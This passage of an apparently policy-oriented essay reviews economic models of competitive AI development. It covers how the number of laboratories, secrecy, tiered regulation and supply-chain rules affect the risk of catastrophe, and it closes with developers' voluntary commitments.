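When e = 0.5, a leader with a capability of 0.8 facing a second team at 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. If the second team is at 0.7, the leader chooses 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent. The table averages the risk over all capabilities between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Risk of disaster if losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Risk if a rival's safe win is worth half as much as winning (e = 0.5) |
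|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

Extra teams add risk because they narrow the expected gap between first and second place. Differences in capability between teams reduce the risk, and doubling the range of capabilities has the same effect as halving the enmity between teams.

A single team has no rivals, so it chooses perfect safety. This result follows from the assumptions that perfect safety is possible and only requires going slower. A real monopolist would still have investors who want revenue soon, and it could misjudge the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. A monopolist that could profit while outsiders bore the damage would also have a reason to cut corners on safety.

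### More firms sharing the same resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team doesn't take resources away from the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) gave each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, and doom becomes more likely.

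They also found a critical number of firms above which firms race even though each expects a loss. As an invented example, suppose the winner gets $100 billion, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and a catastrophe costs each firm's owners $60 billion whether or not the firm took part. With five equal firms, each expects a gain of $4 billion (0.8 × $20 billion − 0.2 × $60 billion). With ten, each expects a loss of $4 billion, but it stays in because it would expect to lose $12 billion if it dropped out.

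Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it makes doom more or less likely depends on the number of firms. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety, according to an article on the research (UChicago Harris, 2026). Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private rivals to slow down.

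The result on fragmentation assumes that the industry's total resources stay the same when the number of firms changes. Researchers could check this by tracking where a laboratory's chips and staff go when it closes. The assumption is reasonable if rivals absorb them, but if the chips go to ordinary cloud customers, the closure also reduces the total resources in the race.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

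Even two firms may race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), each of two firms can change how fast its capability advances at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances.

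The results are simplest when the risk is a constant rate λ. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep level with safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and lasting restraint is impossible when λ is lower than that. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing either way. When λ is higher than (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

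Between these two values, racing and pacing are both stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1. At λ = 0.9, both firms would earn more by pacing, but both will race if each expects the other to.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys its model, the rival can cheat and build a lead before the firm responds. With the same figures and a discount rate of 3, the firms can sustain pacing with a lag about seven times as long at λ = 0.9 as at λ = 0.6. Rules that make developers disclose what their internal models can do would shorten the lag. But California requires summaries of risks from internal use only from large frontier developers, so a rich laboratory with almost no revenue could pull ahead unseen.

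Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that teams take more risk when they know more about each other. In their model, teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn later. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, finding that disclosure makes a race safer if the teams turn out to be far apart and more dangerous if they turn out to be close.

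### A race with numbers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the effect of adding a laboratory. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety and chooses a constant share for capabilities research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning.

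Delay gives safety research more time, which reduces the total hazard. With N laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term reflects the incentive to win the contest. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule that maximized the laboratories' joint payoff would lower it to 0.25 percent.

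| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capabilities. If the risk with three laboratories is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

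The effect of arriving first is easier to check. Gan's κ implies that a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Economists could compare that figure with how many customers real developers have gained from a lead and how many they kept after rivals caught up.

Even on Gan's figures, using compliance costs to concentrate the frontier would be a poor way to make it safer. In the invented market of companies like Alder, three years of compliance costs reduced the share that entered by less than one percentage point. If a fourth laboratory adds 6 points to the risk of catastrophe, so small a reduction in entry lowers the expected risk by less than 0.05 points. A rule that delayed each newcomer's first model by six months would lower the expected risk by about one point.

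Raising the share of computing power devoted to safety does much more. If every laboratory raised it from 5 to 25 percent, the risk with three laboratories would fall from 75 to 54 percent, about as much as if one of them closed. It would fall further if they didn't respond by racing harder and putting all the remaining 75 percent into capabilities. If only one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves, so a speed limit that missed some leading developers would lose much of its value.

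Gan also found that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, open-weight releases are delayed and leave much research private, and foreign rivals can use them too.

### Weaker scrutiny for newcomers

A threshold can also make the frontier less concentrated by letting a newcomer meet a lower safety standard than the established company. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) modeled one incumbent and one entrant. The incumbent faces a stricter safety limit because regulators and the public watch it more closely, and they cite rules based on training compute as one reason.

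Each company trains a simple statistical model on examples. It labels a share a of them with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest answer. The two kinds of answer partly conflict. Let L measure how far apart they are (the average squared difference). With unlimited data, the trained model ends up between them, and its errors are:

- performance loss = (1 − a)²L
- safety violation = a²L

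If the incumbent's safety violation may not exceed τ, the largest share it can devote to performance is a = √(τ/L). Its performance loss is then (√L − √τ)², and extra data does not remove it.

An entrant with no safety limit sets a = 1. Its only handicap is a shortage of data, and its error falls roughly as n^(−ν), where n is the number of examples. It matches the incumbent's performance once n is roughly

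(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

The table sets L = 1 and uses ν = 0.34, an estimate for language models that the researchers borrow from earlier work.

| Incumbent's safety limit (τ) | Examples it can label for performance | Its performance loss | Data the entrant needs, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 90% | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.64 | 80% | 0.04 | 1.7% |
| 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.16% |

Tightening the incumbent's limit makes entry much easier, but the entrant's safety violation is 1, about twice the incumbent's limit in the last row. Customers who switch for better performance get a more dangerous model.

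If the incumbent has limited data, the advantage appears only once the incumbent's dataset is fairly large. Over a middle range of sizes, the amount of data the entrant needs grows as the incumbent's data to the power of 0.75, so when the incumbent's data grows tenfold, the entrant needs about 5.6 times as much as before. Beyond that range, the amount the entrant needs hardly grows.

In the result most relevant to tiering, an entrant with a looser limit than the incumbent's needs more data as the two limits get closer. Halving the difference multiplies the data required by about 8, or by about 15 when the limits are already close. A lighter duty for small developers therefore protects safety better than a full exemption but does less to help them enter the market.

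How far this applies to frontier AI laws depends on whether safety makes a model less useful. Writing a framework or hiring an auditor doesn't, so the mechanism matters only if the duty leads a large developer to weaken a model or hold it back. For example, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, and Z.ai later published a model with a similar ability and weak safeguards. Anthropic's restriction was voluntary, but a law that required the same of large developers alone would create the gap that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. Researchers can measure the conflict between safety and usefulness by comparing a model's performance before and after safety training.

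### Safety along the supply chain

Many AI products pass through two companies, one that creates a general model and another that adapts it. A rule that covers only one of them changes what the other does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modeled a creator that sets the technology's initial level of safety and a specialist that can then raise it. The two companies share the revenue, which grows with final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

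The table shows one of their examples, assuming an equal split of the revenue.

| Rule | Safety added by the creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the creator and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If a rule requires the specialist to ensure a minimum of 0.49, the creator stops contributing to safety, even though the product already exceeded that minimum, because the specialist must now reach it alone if necessary. Setting minimums for both companies makes each better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

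The American frontier laws don't have this flaw because they regulate the developers of large models. A law that covered large customers but exempted their small suppliers would have it. If Brunel had to guarantee the safety of a product built on Alder's model and Alder had no duties, Alder could leave the safety work to Brunel.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found no such backfiring in a more detailed model where several firms buy access to one provider's AI model and compete for customers. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, raise a firm's costs. Safety investment reduces those costs and lets the firm take business from its rivals, so competing firms invest more than the amount that would maximize the industry's combined profit.

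However, each firm can invest less when there are more of them. Suppose the firms sell moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's equations) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. With five firms, each aims for about 53 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry as a whole. But that is about 17 percent less than each of two firms would aim for, because each has smaller sales over which to spread the cost. The provider has more reason to invest as it gains customers, but it may still invest too little because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit.

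Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which explains much of the contrast with the racing models. Competition can reward care when an accident mainly harms the company that caused it, but a company bears only part of the danger it creates when an accident would destroy everyone's business.

### The dangers of depending on a few developers

Having fewer developers reduces the risk from some kinds of failure and increases the risk from others. Suppose each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a year, and any one failure could cause a global catastrophe. The yearly risk of at least one such failure is 9.6 percent with five developers and 7.8 percent with four.

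An outage or security flaw mostly harms the developer's own customers. Five equal developers together fail five times as often as a monopolist, but each failure reaches a fifth as many customers. Concentration is worse if harm grows faster than the number of customers affected, for example because hospitals and banks lose service together and have no substitute. If harm grows with the square of the failing developer's market share, expected harm is proportional to the HHI. Going from five equal developers to four then raises expected harm by a quarter. Having more developers helps less if they train on the same data or copy the same model, because they may share the same flaws.

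Suspending a dominant developer's model is also harder to justify. Suppose a month's suspension would avert a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected benefit of $1 billion. If customers could switch to a rival, the suspension might cost the economy $200 million and would be worthwhile. If half the country's companies depended on the model and had no good alternative, it might cost $5 billion, and an official comparing costs and benefits would leave the model running. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have had a court weigh the harm to users in this way, which would have given the most protection to the developer with the most users.

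Political power is the hardest danger to model. A company that alone controlled the most capable AI could gain great influence over officials, and a government that controlled the company could use its models against opponents. Armstrong and colleagues count a safe win by any team as a success. In their model, fear of the winner's power appears only as enmity, which makes the race more dangerous. A market likely to end with one dominant company may therefore have fewer companies racing but give each more reason to hurry.

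Making the prize smaller would reduce both problems. In Gan's model with three laboratories, cutting the prize from half of what is at stake to a quarter lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, a slightly larger reduction than closing one laboratory would bring. Competition law could limit the prize by making it easier for customers to switch. A windfall clause, in which a company promises to share extreme profits, could also limit it.

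### What developers have done so far

There is little evidence on whether competition has made AI developers less careful. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how rivalry could shorten safety testing, but calls the signs of this in the market tentative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

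Developers have said that they want to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. These statements fit the racing models, in which companies can gain from a rule that binds all of them, but a company that intended to keep racing could make the same statements.

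Their formal commitments are weaker. On 29 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Companies that meet to agree on a slower pace may also have to worry about antitrust law.

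Other industries show that competition doesn't have to erode safety. Drug companies also gain from selling early, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes their not racing to the bottom to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance made small Texas oil drillers safer. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that AI developers could form a jointly owned insurer that would set minimum standards and police its members.

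Researchers would have better evidence if they knew how long each developer tests its models, how much it spends on safety, and whether either figure drops after a rival's release. The safety summaries that the states require could provide some of this information. But only large frontier developers have to publish them, so researchers will struggle to tell whether smaller competitors are more or less careful.
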